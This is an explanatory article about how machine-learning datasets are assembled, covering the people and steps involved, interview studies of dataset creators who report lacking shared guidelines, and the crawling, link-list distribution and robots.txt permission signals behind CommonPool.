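# How machine-learning datasets are made without shared guidelines

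## How a machine-learning dataset is made

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or sound recordings, that people assemble to build or test a computer model. The programmer supplies examples instead of writing out the rules, as in ordinary software, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a large mathematical formula until its output fits the examples. The adjusted formula is the model. Each example is called an instance. It may have a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give (the word "dog" for a picture of a dog), and metadata, which is information about the example, such as a picture's date and the make of the camera.

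### Training datasets and benchmarks

A training dataset is the material a model learns from. A benchmark is a dataset that researchers use to test models and compare their scores. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston compares training data to a study guide, validation data to practice tests that developers give while they are still adjusting the model, and testing data to the final exam. Testing data must be kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on images it was trained on and badly on new ones. Khan and Hanna (2022) note in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development* that many of the large public datasets serve as benchmarks, while others are used only for training.

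If a subject is missing from the training data, the model mostly fails to learn it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately removed medicine from a large body of educational web text. They used a classifier to find and take out medical words and passages, then trained language models on the rest. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. With the most effective filtering, the model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Most gaps in datasets are accidental and far less complete, but they affect models in the same way.

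A benchmark shapes models less directly, by influencing which versions developers keep. If one test photograph in fifty shows a street at night, a model that fails on every night picture can still score 98 per cent, and developers who look only at the score have no reason to fix it. A broader benchmark can reveal such a fault. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a benchmark built at Sony AI from 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who had agreed to take part. With it, the researchers found that models performed worse on older people, a bias that earlier work had not documented. They have also described in unusual detail how they built the dataset.

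One dataset can also be used to train many models. CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its sister datasets. Developers used its predecessor, LAION-5B, to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Imagen. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) compares datasets to infrastructure because everything else depends on them and people take them for granted until they break.

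### The people involved

Suppose three university researchers want a model that spots pedestrians in images from a camera above a road crossing, so that the signal can give slow walkers more time. They plan a dataset of 5,000 street photographs with a box around every pedestrian. One photograph shows a woman crossing a road in the rain.

She is the data subject, the person the picture is about. The man who took it is normally the copyright holder. He posted it on his blog. The company that runs the blogging service is the website host, and it sets the terms on which automated programs may copy from the site. A crawler operator, such as the nonprofit Common Crawl, runs a program that follows links across the web and archives the pages it finds, including this one.

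The three researchers who pick the photograph out of the archive are the dataset creators. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, notes that creators usually appear as authors on the paper that introduces a dataset. The researchers pay a labeller to draw the boxes. A distributor, such as the online platform Hugging Face, hosts the finished dataset, and a user downloads it, perhaps for a purpose the creators never considered. Hong and colleagues, who define most of these roles, also include the person the eventual model makes decisions about, who in this example is anyone waiting at the crossing.

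One person can hold several roles. A photographer who posts a self-portrait is both data subject and copyright holder, and dataset creators on a tight budget often do their own labelling. The woman in the rain holds only one role, has had no dealings with the people in the other roles, and may not know that the photograph exists.

### The steps

*Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) divides the process into six phases, from defining what to collect to circulation. Hutchinson and colleagues divide it into five, each with its own written record. A finer division gives ten steps: setting a purpose, choosing sources, collecting, labelling, filtering, checking, documenting, releasing, maintaining and withdrawing.

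The purpose of a dataset determines what belongs in it. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a team ask at this point who will use the data, whether an existing dataset would do, and what harm somebody could do with it. The three researchers have to decide whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. They also decide that the dataset is for detecting people and never for recognising them, which will affect how they handle faces.

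The researchers could photograph crossings themselves, pay people to send in pictures, reuse another group's dataset, or search a web crawl. The choice often depends on cost. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) puts the cost of collecting Sony's images at about $308,500, or roughly $30 a photograph. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, and neither sum covers the 25 staff who worked on the project. At $30 a photograph, a collection the size of CommonPool would cost about $380 billion. The researchers' 5,000 photographs would cost $150,000, which they do not have, so they choose the web crawl.

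The researchers then extract from the archive the addresses of pictures whose captions mention a street, and download the files. CommonPool's creators worked this way with web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, downloading 16.8 billion images and keeping 12.8 billion. Researchers collecting street pictures have to choose the search words. If the words are all English, most of the streets will be in places where people write captions in English.

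Next, the team must tell the labellers what counts as a pedestrian, including whether to draw a box around a man half hidden behind a bus or a face on a poster. If the written instructions don't cover posters, each labeller will decide alone. The team must also decide how many people label each picture and what to do when they disagree. Labellers can't determine some facts from a picture, so Sony asked the people in its photographs to report their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and hired annotators only for what an outsider can see, such as the outline of a body. Ciston cites research on outsourced labelling in which workers mostly got either-or choices and encouragement to ignore ambiguity.

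A filter is an automatic rule or model that decides which items stay. The researchers want to drop duplicates, pornography and pictures too blurred to use, and they must choose a threshold for blur. A strict threshold will remove many pictures taken at night or on wet days, probably including the one of the woman in the rain, and the model will then be weakest in the conditions where drivers are also weakest. Filtering is also the standard way to select text for language models, though Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, observes that it discards data when researchers keep wanting more, and tests whether it is needed at all when the computing budget for training is very large.

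The researchers check whether the dataset matches what they set out to make. They might open 200 photographs at random, count the wrong boxes, and decide what error rate to accept. They also set some photographs aside for testing, and keep pictures of the same crossing from appearing in both the training and test sets. Checks can reveal problems late in the process. Sony's team had aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups by age, pronouns and ancestry, but Hutiri and Hoag record that the finished set has too many younger people and too few older ones.

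Documenting means writing all this down for people who were not there, often in a datasheet, a document that answers a fixed list of questions about a dataset. Our researchers must decide how much to admit. They know by now that they have few night pictures, but saying so frankly could put off users and reviewers.

The creators then decide whether to release the dataset, to whom, and in what form. CommonPool's creators published a table of web addresses and captions that anyone can use to fetch the images themselves. Sony makes users register, state their purpose and accept terms that forbid training models on the photographs, except to detect or reduce bias. Sometimes the right choice is to withhold the data. One creator told Orr and Crawford that his team never released its satellite images of destroyed villages and refugee camps in Darfur because it feared an armed group would use them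 to find targets.

Maintaining a dataset depends mostly on having someone to respond when users report problems. For example, a user might report forty misplaced bounding boxes after the student who knew the labelling rules has graduated. Hutchinson and colleagues want a written maintenance plan with a named maintainer, a funder, and a way for outsiders to contest what the data contain.

Researchers may withdraw one item or a whole dataset. If the woman in the rain finds her picture and objects, they can delete it from the copy they control but can do little about other copies. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots, promises to remove a participant's recordings from its own public copies within fourteen business days, but warns participants that it cannot recall what others have already downloaded. Of the 27 datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with their own, the creators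 had revoked seven, mostly without saying why. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, by Ananny, Corry and colleagues, found no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset.

Teams rarely complete the steps in a straight sequence. Egele and colleagues describe a team that runs an online survey but forgets to ask for consent to use the answers, so it can't use any of the data. They advise going through the whole cycle quickly on a small scale first, while mistakes are still easy to fix. Ten photographs of crossings would have been enough to raise the question about the poster.

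### Guidelines, formats and requirements

Guidelines, documentation formats and requirements are easy to confuse. A guideline is advice on what to do. It might advise a team to blur every face before release, and Ciston's advice for data that people never fully consented to is "just don't build it". A documentation format is a list of things to report, such as whether the team blurred the faces. A requirement is a rule that somebody enforces, such as a law or a conference's condition for accepting a paper.

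A team can complete a documentation format perfectly and still have a bad dataset, because "No, we did not blur the faces" counts as a full answer. Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's creators said in its datasheet that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data.

In 2025 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, made it compulsory for papers in its dataset track to supply metadata in Croissant, a format that software can read. For 2026 the organisers also ask for responsible-AI information in the Croissant file. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) warns that reviewers will see a flag on any dataset without this information. These rules cover what researchers must report about a dataset, but not how they should collect the data.

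People in the field use these words loosely. Egele and colleagues call datasheets guidelines, and NeurIPS calls its compulsory hosting rules "Hosting Guidelines". Even where guidelines exist, applying them takes work. In an essay titled *FHIBE*, the leader of the Sony team recalls assuming that it would not be so difficult to apply the ethical best practices that the team and others had already set out, but the project took more than three years.

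Few dataset creators have Sony's resources. Whatever their field, they face much the same problems: finding good data, representing people fairly, keeping out harmful material, and respecting privacy and copyright, all with little money or time. The creators Orr and Crawford interviewed say they have no common rules for dealing with these problems and make up their own solutions as they go.

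## What dataset creators say about the lack of guidelines

The complaint about missing guidelines comes from interviews with 18 creators of prominent datasets. Will Orr and Kate Crawford wrote to 47 creators between July and September 2022, and 18 agreed to talk for about an hour. Twelve had made their datasets at universities, four at non-profit organisations and two at companies. Two papers came out of the interviews. *Building Better Datasets* reports the creators' advice, and Orr and Crawford's *The social construction of datasets* (2024) describes the conditions they worked in.

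Some of the 18 had collected web material in bulk: Common Crawl, the image sets LAION-400M and LAION-5B, the Flickr collection YFCC100M, and C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl's text. Others had built tests of language skills (SQuAD 2.0, GLUE, SuperGLUE, Words in Context, TweetEval, WinoGrad and WinoGrande) or records of people's tastes (Amazon Reviews and MovieLens). The rest worked with pictures, video or sound: satellite photographs in WorldStrat, emotional expression in IEMOCAP, human actions in UCF101, indoor scenes in Taskonomy, and people assembling furniture in IKEA Assembly.

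The creators described the same difficulties, though their work ranged from filming volunteers with a flat-pack table to downloading five billion images. One of them, Oršolić of the WorldStrat team, said "there's no real guidelines" for handling these difficulties.

### A task more than a profession

Orr and Crawford call dataset creation a fragmented field, and some of their participants doubted that it was a field. McAuley, who made Amazon Reviews, said, "It's just something people do." A creator of C4 did not identify as a "dataset person". Many participants saw the dataset as a dull but necessary step toward a model, which would get the credit.

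Without shared guidelines, practical knowledge doesn't spread far between teams. In Knowing Machines' *Dataset Creators*, a podcast episode about the study, Chandra Bhagavatula guesses that his team spent two months going back and forth with paid contributors before the contributors could write questions in the format WinoGrande needed. He says that kind of work doesn't make it into research papers. Another team could read the WinoGrande paper closely and still need its own two months. Several participants wanted to change this. Gould, of IKEA Assembly, hoped creators would compare methods and agree on some best practices, and others praised NeurIPS for opening a track for dataset papers.

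Orr and Crawford found four themes in every interview: scale, resources, shortcuts and accountability.

Many creators started out believing that bigger is better. McAuley's first thought was to collect the biggest dataset of its kind that he could. Creators also hoped that a huge number of good items would outweigh the bad ones. But a larger dataset also contains more bad items, and beyond a certain size nobody can look through it. Even so, Nagel of Common Crawl had heard complaints that the archive was "not big enough".

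Resources meant money, computing power, staff and time. Nagel was the only person at Common Crawl with the skills to collect the data and prepare it for release, and so took on only tasks that could be done in a short period. Others were rushing to meet a conference deadline, or feared that a rival group was building the same thing. Robin Jia, of SQuAD 2.0, says in the podcast that a team paying crowd workers has the budget for only one full-scale attempt, which leaves little room to learn from a first version.

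To save time, creators used automatic filters instead of reading the data, and they treated publication or a high citation count as proof that a dataset was sound. One creator of TweetEval, which combines existing datasets, said the team didn't check for bias because most of those datasets had already been published.

The creators were most ambivalent about accountability. Google researchers made C4 to train a language model called T5. One of the nine people who worked on T5 recalled that nobody in the group was "the dataset person" who would make the data as good as possible. Creators tended to hand responsibility to their lawyers before release and to their users afterwards, though some admitted that the decisions had been their own.

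The four themes are closely connected. A team that wants a very large dataset can't read all of it, so it filters the data automatically. Once a filter has selected the data, everyone on the team can easily feel that the choices were not theirs.

### Problems inside and around a project

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people between November 2023 and March 2024. Each had made at least one dataset meant to be fair. The researchers did not define "fair", and the interviewees' answers covered the mix of people in the data, the treatment of the workers who collect and label it, and free access to the finished dataset.

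Zhao and colleagues sorted the problems into two groups. Some arise at a particular stage of a dataset's life, using the five stages defined by Hutchinson and colleagues. Others come from the setting in which the dataset is made and affect every stage. The table gives an example of each.

| Where the problem arises | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| *Stage:* requirements | Choosing among more than two dozen definitions of fairness |
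| *Stage:* design | Using only two genders because the medical records contain only two |
| *Stage:* implementation | Judging labellers' expertise when the firm supplying them hides who they are |
| *Stage:* evaluation | Showing that a dataset is fair when there is no fair one to compare it with |
| *Stage:* maintenance | Replacing items that vanish from the web, and finding out who uses the data |
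| *Level:* individual | Noticing one's own assumptions |
| *Level:* discipline | Getting recognition in a field that prizes new models |
| *Level:* organisation | Paying for experts, decent wages and years of upkeep |
| *Level:* regulation | Working out what the law of a particular country allows |
| *Level:* society | Choosing one idea of fairness when people disagree and opinions change |

Written advice on, for example, finer categories or ways to keep track of users could help with much of the upper half of the table. It would help less with the lower half. One participant offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label radiology data and still had trouble finding any. Legal problems are a partial exception, since a short guide might make some of them clear at the start. Another participant worked on a clinical dataset before learning that French privacy law prohibited its release.

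Lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because people at Google report similar confusion. For *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten Google colleagues who work with data for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. All ten named data quality as their biggest challenge, but they had no agreed definition of it. One said that somebody may think a dataset is excellent while others disagree, and that there is no objective test. Another said that people can't agree on criteria for safety data, "let alone apply that criteria at scale".

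All ten people inspected examples by eye in spreadsheets, and most also wrote their own analysis code. Those who build tools explained this by saying that the field was too new to have settled on a method. Those who build or test models thought their needs were too unusual for a common tool, but the needs they described to the researchers overlapped. Six people wanted a summary of a dataset's main features with the matching examples.

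Participants also told Qian and colleagues that relying on spreadsheets was their own habit, not best practice, and that other people probably had something more sophisticated. If creators elsewhere assume the same, that would help explain why so many of them work alone on problems they share, because people who believe everyone else has a proper method are unlikely to say that they lack one.

### Has the picture changed?

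For *Advancing Data Equity* (2025), Cunningham, Shao and colleagues surveyed 47 people in the United States who work on language datasets. They ran the survey in late 2023, so it covers the same period as Zhao's interviews. About three quarters of the respondents had collected or labelled training data, but fewer than a quarter had experience of reducing bias in it. Two of the five people in a follow-up discussion in March 2024 complained that the industry has no common standard for data quality.

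Newer interviews show that law has become a larger part of the work. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the European Union between April and December 2025, ten in technical or data jobs and four in legal compliance. Much of their work falls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data, and its AI Act, which requires representative training and testing data for systems it classes as high-risk. The participants described a gap between the principles in these laws and daily engineering work. They were also unsure where the technical team's responsibility ended and the lawyers' began, and much of the checking happened only in response to problems or audits.

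Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 people in nine organisations between April and June 2026. One interviewee, who works on large general-purpose models, said a text goes into the training data only if it has a permissive licence or an explicit contract, which is a stricter rule than any that Orr and Crawford's participants mention. The same person said that telling legal from illegal data at that scale was impossible, and that the difficulty could paralyse the work. The engineers in the car industry were more concerned about accurate sensors and covering rare situations on the road than about privacy law.

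Responsibility was still scattered even in companies with specialist data staff. Gopinath and colleagues describe organisations in which separate teams look after a data source, a model and a check, but nobody is in charge of the whole chain. A fault can therefore pass through several stages that all look correct. The C4 creator remembered a similar problem in a group of nine.

Methods still differ from team to team. *CuratorKIT* (2026), which presents software for preparing language-model data, describes most projects as strings of separate scripts with no shared record of why an item failed a check. The software's developers have reason to stress the problem because they are offering a remedy, but their description fits what Qian and colleagues heard at Google. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or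 use collections of prompts for provoking harmful answers from a model. Participants saw the task as either open-ended exploration or classification, depending on their discipline.

Dataset creators in 2026 seem to face more legal rules than those in 2022, but they don't seem to agree much more about method. The comparison is loose because the studies had different questions and participants.

### Who took part

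Everyone in these studies volunteered to take part. Fewer than four in ten of the creators Orr and Crawford approached agreed. Zhao and colleagues contacted 204 people, of whom 95 never answered, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify. People who volunteer for an interview about fair datasets probably care about the subject more than most. This could distort the results in either direction, because they may notice gaps that others overlook but are also more likely to have read whatever guidance exists. Cunningham and colleagues recruited partly through networks concerned with fairness in AI, and warn that their respondents may already have been inclined towards the topic.

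Most participants in the two largest studies of dataset creators were Western academics. Twenty-three of Zhao's 30 participants worked at universities, and 27 lived in North America or Europe. Two thirds of Orr and Crawford's interviews were with people in the United States, and the others were with people in Britain, Australia and the rest of Europe. Neither study included anybody based in East Asia.

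Company insiders are scarce in these studies too. Crawford says in the podcast that researchers at big technology firms often aren't free to describe how they make large datasets. Only two of her 18 participants had made their datasets at companies, and only four of Zhao's 30 worked in industry. Qian and colleagues studied a large firm, but it was their own employer, and they spoke to only ten people. Gopinath and colleagues included people from nine organisations, though nine of their 16 participants work on vehicles or other safety-critical systems.

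A company might have a detailed internal manual with all the guidance the university creators lacked, and these interviews would probably not reveal it. The few insiders who talked to Orr and Crawford had legal departments that told them what they could not publish, and a creator of YFCC100M remembered "navigating a narrow path". But the lawyers were mainly protecting the company from liability and rarely looked at the data itself.

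### Missing, unknown or too weak

A dataset creator who says "there are no guidelines" could mean that nobody has written any, that guidelines exist but the creator doesn't know about them, or that the guidelines are too vague to settle a decision and nobody enforces them. In the third case, researchers deciding whether to blur a woman's face in a street photograph might read that they should weigh privacy against usefulness, but still not know what to do, and nobody would object to either choice. The first problem requires someone to write guidelines, the second to publicize them, and the third to make them more precise and enforce them.

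Some guidance did exist, so the claim that there is none is wrong if taken literally. Crawford is a co-author of *Datasheets for Datasets*, which had circulated since 2018, and of *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, which appeared the month before her interviews began. Several of the creators she and Orr interviewed had filled in datasheets, including Oršolić's WorldStrat team, and his colleague Cornebise was proud of how long theirs was. Oršolić can hardly have meant that there were no documents. The word "real" probably matters, because he seems to have wanted advice on what to do, and a datasheet is only a team's record of what it did.

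The claim that no guidelines exist is more accurate for older datasets. IEMOCAP dates from 2008 and UCF101 from 2012, so their creators had no datasheets to consult. The claim also holds for a few specific problems. In 2022 Orr and Crawford found no clear way to get consent from people whose data a team has scraped, and no established way to remove personal information from copies that others have already downloaded. Better-written guidelines alone would not solve these problems, because nobody yet had a workable method to put in them.

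Some evidence suggests that creators don't know what guidance is available. Zhao and colleagues report that their participants had limited awareness of published guidance, and quote one who could not remember coming across any explicit guidelines for collecting fair datasets. They suggest that much of this guidance appeared outside the conferences machine-learning researchers normally follow. One of their examples is the paper by Hutchinson and colleagues whose five stages they had borrowed. The finding is striking because the participants had set out to make fair datasets and should have been the most likely to look for help.

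The evidence is also thin, because Zhao and colleagues don't say how many participants were unaware of existing guidance, and their interview guide doesn't ask about particular documents. Some of the researchers work at Sony AI and had published guidance of their own, so they had a reason to notice that people weren't reading it.

Cunningham and colleagues asked respondents about the section on algorithmic discrimination in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in 2022. Around 60 per cent knew it slightly or not at all, and 15 per cent knew it very well. Yet 94 per cent thought that an AI Bill of Rights was at least moderately important. The *Blueprint* is a general policy document about automated systems, so these answers are only indirect evidence that people don't know the literature on datasets. Practitioners at Google knew of the available tools for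 exploring data and had tried them, but found them too narrow, so ignorance was not the main obstacle there.

The broadest evidence is for the view that guidance exists but leaves the hard decisions open. Zhao's participants disagreed about what fairness is, and one doubted that there could ever be a "gold standard". Another said that race does not work in South Asia as it does in America, so teams working with South Asian data can't simply follow advice written for American data. A third said that a dataset can't be diverse in every respect at once, because a team that insists on balancing races may have to accept less balance in places or times of day. A guideline can require a team to explain such a choice, but a general guideline can't settle it, because the choice depends on what the dataset is for.

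Wang and Groth's interview participants had trouble turning laws into engineering, and wanted to know which steps, records and checks would count as sufficient evidence of compliance. Neither missing rules nor ignorance of them can explain this trouble, because the participants work under binding laws that compliance staff know well.

Most guidance outside the law is also non-binding. One of Zhao's participants had never heard teammates mention that a dataset should be fair, and said that people in the field use whatever data they can get. Other creators knew what they wanted but lacked the resources to get it. Gould would have liked equal numbers of men and women in IKEA Assembly, but his team was short of time and money, so it kept all its footage, most of which showed men. No rule prevented the team from releasing the dataset.

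## Obtaining data: crawling, link lists and signals of permission

A team that films volunteers, as the IKEA Assembly team did, can ask each of them for permission, but it has to pay for every hour of footage. Most other ways of getting data cost less and involve asking for permission less often.

| Way of getting data | What the team pays for | Whose permission it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Computing power and storage | Nobody's, except that site owners had not told the crawler to stay away |
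| Scraping one site | A program written for that site | The site's, if its terms allow scraping, and the contributors', if they chose open licences |
| Reusing an older dataset | Very little | At most, whatever the first team got for its own purpose |
| Paying people to produce data | Fees, instructions and checking | The contributors', for the uses the team described to them |
| Licensing existing material | A fee and legal work | The copyright holder's, though not always that of the people shown |

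Common Crawl runs a web crawler, which takes a great deal of computing power, and gives its archive away. Nagel told Orr and Crawford that the aim was to let researchers, students and small companies work with web data without running their own crawler. The three researchers who want street photographs need little more than storage and programming time to use the archive. It comes without any agreement from the photographer or the woman in the rain.

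Dataset creators who scrape a single site have only one set of terms to read, and sometimes the site's contributors have given a kind of permission. The pictures in YFCC100M had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse work on certain conditions, and one of the dataset's creators said that because of this "we could just publish that". Orr and Crawford think this confuses a licence with consent. The people who uploaded pictures rarely knew that anyone would use them for machine learning, and at the time Orr and Crawford wrote, no Creative Commons licence specifically forbade it.

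Reusing a dataset is quick, but later users may miss the conditions its creators set. CommonPool's creators say that their dataset is for academic research and that they do not condone training deployed models on it. Yet Hong and colleagues point out that its licence allows commercial use and covers only the table of links and captions, not the pictures. Companies also reuse public datasets. McAuley gets many questions from people at Amazon about his Amazon Reviews dataset, and suspects that they use it while they wait for official permission to use the company's own data.

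A team that pays for data can agree on the permitted uses in advance. Sony did so with the people in its photographs, at about $30 a picture. The three researchers might instead license 5,000 existing street scenes from a photo agency, with a contract that lets them train a model and publish the pictures. They would then have the copyright holders' permission, but a woman who happened to be crossing the road in one of the pictures would not have agreed to either use.

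### From a web archive to CommonPool

CommonPool's creators started with Common Crawl's snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022 and released the dataset in April 2023 as part of a project called DataComp. In a web page's code, a picture appears as a tag containing the address of the image file and often alternative text, which describes the picture for people who cannot see it. The creators extracted these pairs of addresses and texts, removed duplicates, and used the texts as captions, so nobody had to write captions for billions of pictures.

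Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that the extraction ignored the address of the page on which a picture appeared. Image files are often stored on a different server from the page that displays them, so the file's address may not show whose page it was. This makes it much harder to find out later what the owner allowed.

The creators then downloaded 16.8 billion pictures. They ran automatic filters to discard pornographic and otherwise offensive pictures and captions, and a face detector to record where faces were so that they could be blurred. They also removed pictures that appeared in the benchmarks they meant to use for testing. In all, they dropped about a quarter of the pictures.

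At this point the creators had the image files, but they published only a table. If the photograph of the woman in the rain were in CommonPool, its row would hold the address of the image file, a caption such as "wet crossing, November", the picture's dimensions and the position of her face. It would also hold a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if the file does. It would not hold the address of the photographer's blog post. A script that comes with the table downloads each picture from its address, so every user has to scrape the web again.

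CommonPool's table comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million pairs to the full 12.8 billion, and each size contains the smaller ones. Auditors and teams with little storage can therefore work on just a part of it.

### Why creators release links or instructions

Publishing links is partly a way to avoid liability. Some creators told Orr and Crawford that company lawyers forbade them to publish images and made them publish links instead. The stated reason was that people could then remove their own pictures, but Orr and Crawford describe the practice as a common technique for avoiding legal accountability. LAION-5B is also a table of links. Hong and colleagues report that when somebody found their medical records through the dataset and asked for their removal, one of its makers answered that the website hosting them was responsible, because LAION's team was "not hosting any of these images".

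The C4 team at Google had even less freedom. Google's lawyers would not let it publish the dataset, only instructions for making it from public sources. One of the creators recalled that this was because Google would never release its own scrape of the web and also didn't want to clean up somebody else's, which would mean saying "this web content is better than this web content". Anyone who wanted C4 had to run the instructions on Common Crawl's archive.

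Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so two people who follow the C4 instructions carefully should get nearly the same text. But a writer who deletes a page from the web doesn't remove it from the archive. If a dataset is published as a table of links, a photographer who deletes a picture also keeps it from everyone who runs the download script afterwards. This is an advantage over publishing the files, but only someone who controls the web address can remove a picture this way. The woman in the rain would have to find out about the photograph and then persuade the photographer or the blogging service to take it down.

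### What the users take on

A link-only dataset also shrinks over time because pictures can be deleted. When Lee and colleagues tried to download the smallest version of CommonPool, they got 9.8 million of its 12.8 million images. In the next size up they got 98.3 million of 128 million, so nearly a quarter of each version had gone about two years after the dataset's release. Two teams that download it a year apart will train on somewhat different pictures, and if one team's model is better, the difference in data may be part of the reason.

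Some addresses still work but lead to something else. The owner of an address can replace the picture, either innocently or to feed bad examples to models (data poisoning). Users can compare the hash of each download with the one in the table and discard anything that doesn't match. This also discards pictures that a website has saved again at a different quality, and it can't recover the originals.

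Downloading is a large job in itself. At 1,000 images a second, fetching all of CommonPool would take about five months. One of the creators of YFCC100M remembered crashing file systems with that dataset, because big research computers work best with a few large files and the team had millions of tiny ones. Some websites also block scripts by making visitors prove they are human.

The user also becomes responsible for the scraping. Lee and colleagues argue that anyone who runs the script must follow the rules of every site it visits. They add that many users may not realise this, because an openly released dataset gives the impression that its creators have already dealt with permission. They recommend that creators either warn users plainly or take on the responsibility themselves by distributing image files with the owners' consent. They also want future tables to include the address of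 the page where each picture appeared.

### Robots.txt, site terms and polite crawling

Website owners can tell automatic visitors to keep out in a text file called robots.txt. The file consists of groups of lines. Each group names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that it should or should not fetch:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

This file contains a request for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to stay away from the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler not named in the file, and those should avoid only the drafts folder.

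Robots.txt works only if a crawler's operator programs the crawler to read the file and follow it. Hong and colleagues describe the protocol as not legally enforceable, although Lee and colleagues note that it has legal force in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research. What programmers call polite crawling includes obeying robots.txt, identifying the crawler by name so that site owners can complain about it or ban it, and waiting between requests to avoid overloading small sites. Common Crawl's crawler identifies itself as CCBot and obeys robots.txt.

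According to Lee and colleagues, CommonPool's download script gives no crawler name by default, so a ban on a named crawler doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't check a site's current robots.txt. Hong and colleagues report that a developer of the software said this was for practical reasons, and that the script does follow "do not crawl" tags on individual images. But an owner who has just banned crawlers from a whole site has little reason to tag every image too.

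Checking robots.txt files would add some work, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. For their study, Lee and colleagues requested 434,498 of these files to cover 21.5 million images from the most common domains, or about one extra request for every 50 images. Small sites would probably require more requests per image, because each supplies only a few images.

A site's terms of service may also forbid scraping. They are legal documents in ordinary prose, so a script can't simply look up the answer as it can in robots.txt. The terms and robots.txt can also contradict each other. If a blogging service bans scraping in its terms but allows every crawler in its robots.txt, a crawler that follows only robots.txt will still copy the blogs.

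### Counting the restrictions in CommonPool

Lee and colleagues wanted to know how often owners had signalled some restriction on the images in CommonPool. They took its two smallest versions, kept the pairs with English captions, and downloaded the images that were still online, leaving subsets of 4.8 million and 47.7 million.

They searched for copyright notices in the captions, in text visible in the images, and in the copyright field that cameras and editing programs can store in an image file. In the larger subset they found notices for 1.22 million images, or 2.55 per cent. The full CommonPool is a hundred times as large as the version this subset came from, so they estimate that it contains about 122 million images with notices. The scaling looks reasonable because the share in the smaller subset was almost identical, at 2.56 per cent.

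The 122 million figure is best read as a count of pictures whose owners had said something about their rights, including some who had given permission. It leaves out pictures with captions in other languages and photographs without a copyright notice, which are still under copyright in the United States. The researchers counted any copyright field that wasn't empty, and their search terms for captions and visible writing included Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on conditions.

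The notices rarely appeared in more than one place. In the smaller subset, the three searches produced 123,843 hits on 123,096 different images, so fewer than 750 images appeared in more than one search. Checking only the captions would have missed more than 90% of the images with notices.

Watermarks, the names or logos that owners print across their pictures, were more common. The researchers checked 955 random CommonPool images and found watermarks on 106, which puts the true share at about 9 to 13 per cent. At that rate the whole dataset has more than a billion watermarked pictures. Software is poor at finding them. The best of the four programs they tested on these images missed four in ten of the watermarks, and about half of the images it flagged had none. LAION-5B comes with a watermark score for each picture, but in a sample of 1,308 images, using the score with the usual threshold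 missed nearly half the watermarks, and two thirds of the pictures flagged had none.

The researchers also read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images. About 60 per cent of these images were under terms that forbid scraping, and a third were under terms that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes. Few of the bans were specifically about AI, and only 3.2 per cent of the images were under terms that forbid both scraping and AI use without exceptions.

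The researchers read the terms of only the top 50 domains, which supplied about 45 per cent of the images in CommonPool's English subsets, so the 60 per cent does not apply to CommonPool as a whole. Many of those terms may also have been the wrong ones, because more than a quarter of the images came from companies that store and deliver files for other websites, and almost a fifth from website hosting services. If a shop keeps its photographs on Amazon's servers, the image address leads to Amazon's terms. The shop's own terms may be stricter or looser, but an auditor can't easily check them without the address of the shop's page.

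By contrast, site owners do single out AI crawlers in robots.txt. Of the images from the top 50 domains in the smaller subset, 578,498 came from sites with a rule for GPTBot, and 93 per cent of those came from sites that banned it entirely. The general rule, which applies to crawlers without a rule of their own, banned them entirely for only 3.9 per cent of the images it covered. Most of these owners seem willing to let search engines visit but don't want to supply AI companies. An anonymous download script falls under the general rule, so it can collect pictures for AI training from a site that has banned GPTBot, CCBot and every other AI crawler by name.

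### When permission changes after the crawl

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that bans CCBot should not be in its archive. Yet in the smaller subset, Lee and colleagues found 313,920 images on sites that ban CCBot completely, about 15 per cent of the images from the top 50 domains. They attribute this to owners adding the ban after Common Crawl had visited. The dates are consistent with this, since CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022 and many owners began to restrict AI scraping in 2023.

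The best-known study of this change is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), in which Longpre, Mahari and colleagues tracked the rules of websites used in text datasets, including C4. Lee and colleagues, who borrowed part of its method, cite its findings that both terms of service and robots.txt files had become more restrictive, and that a site's terms often didn't match its robots.txt.

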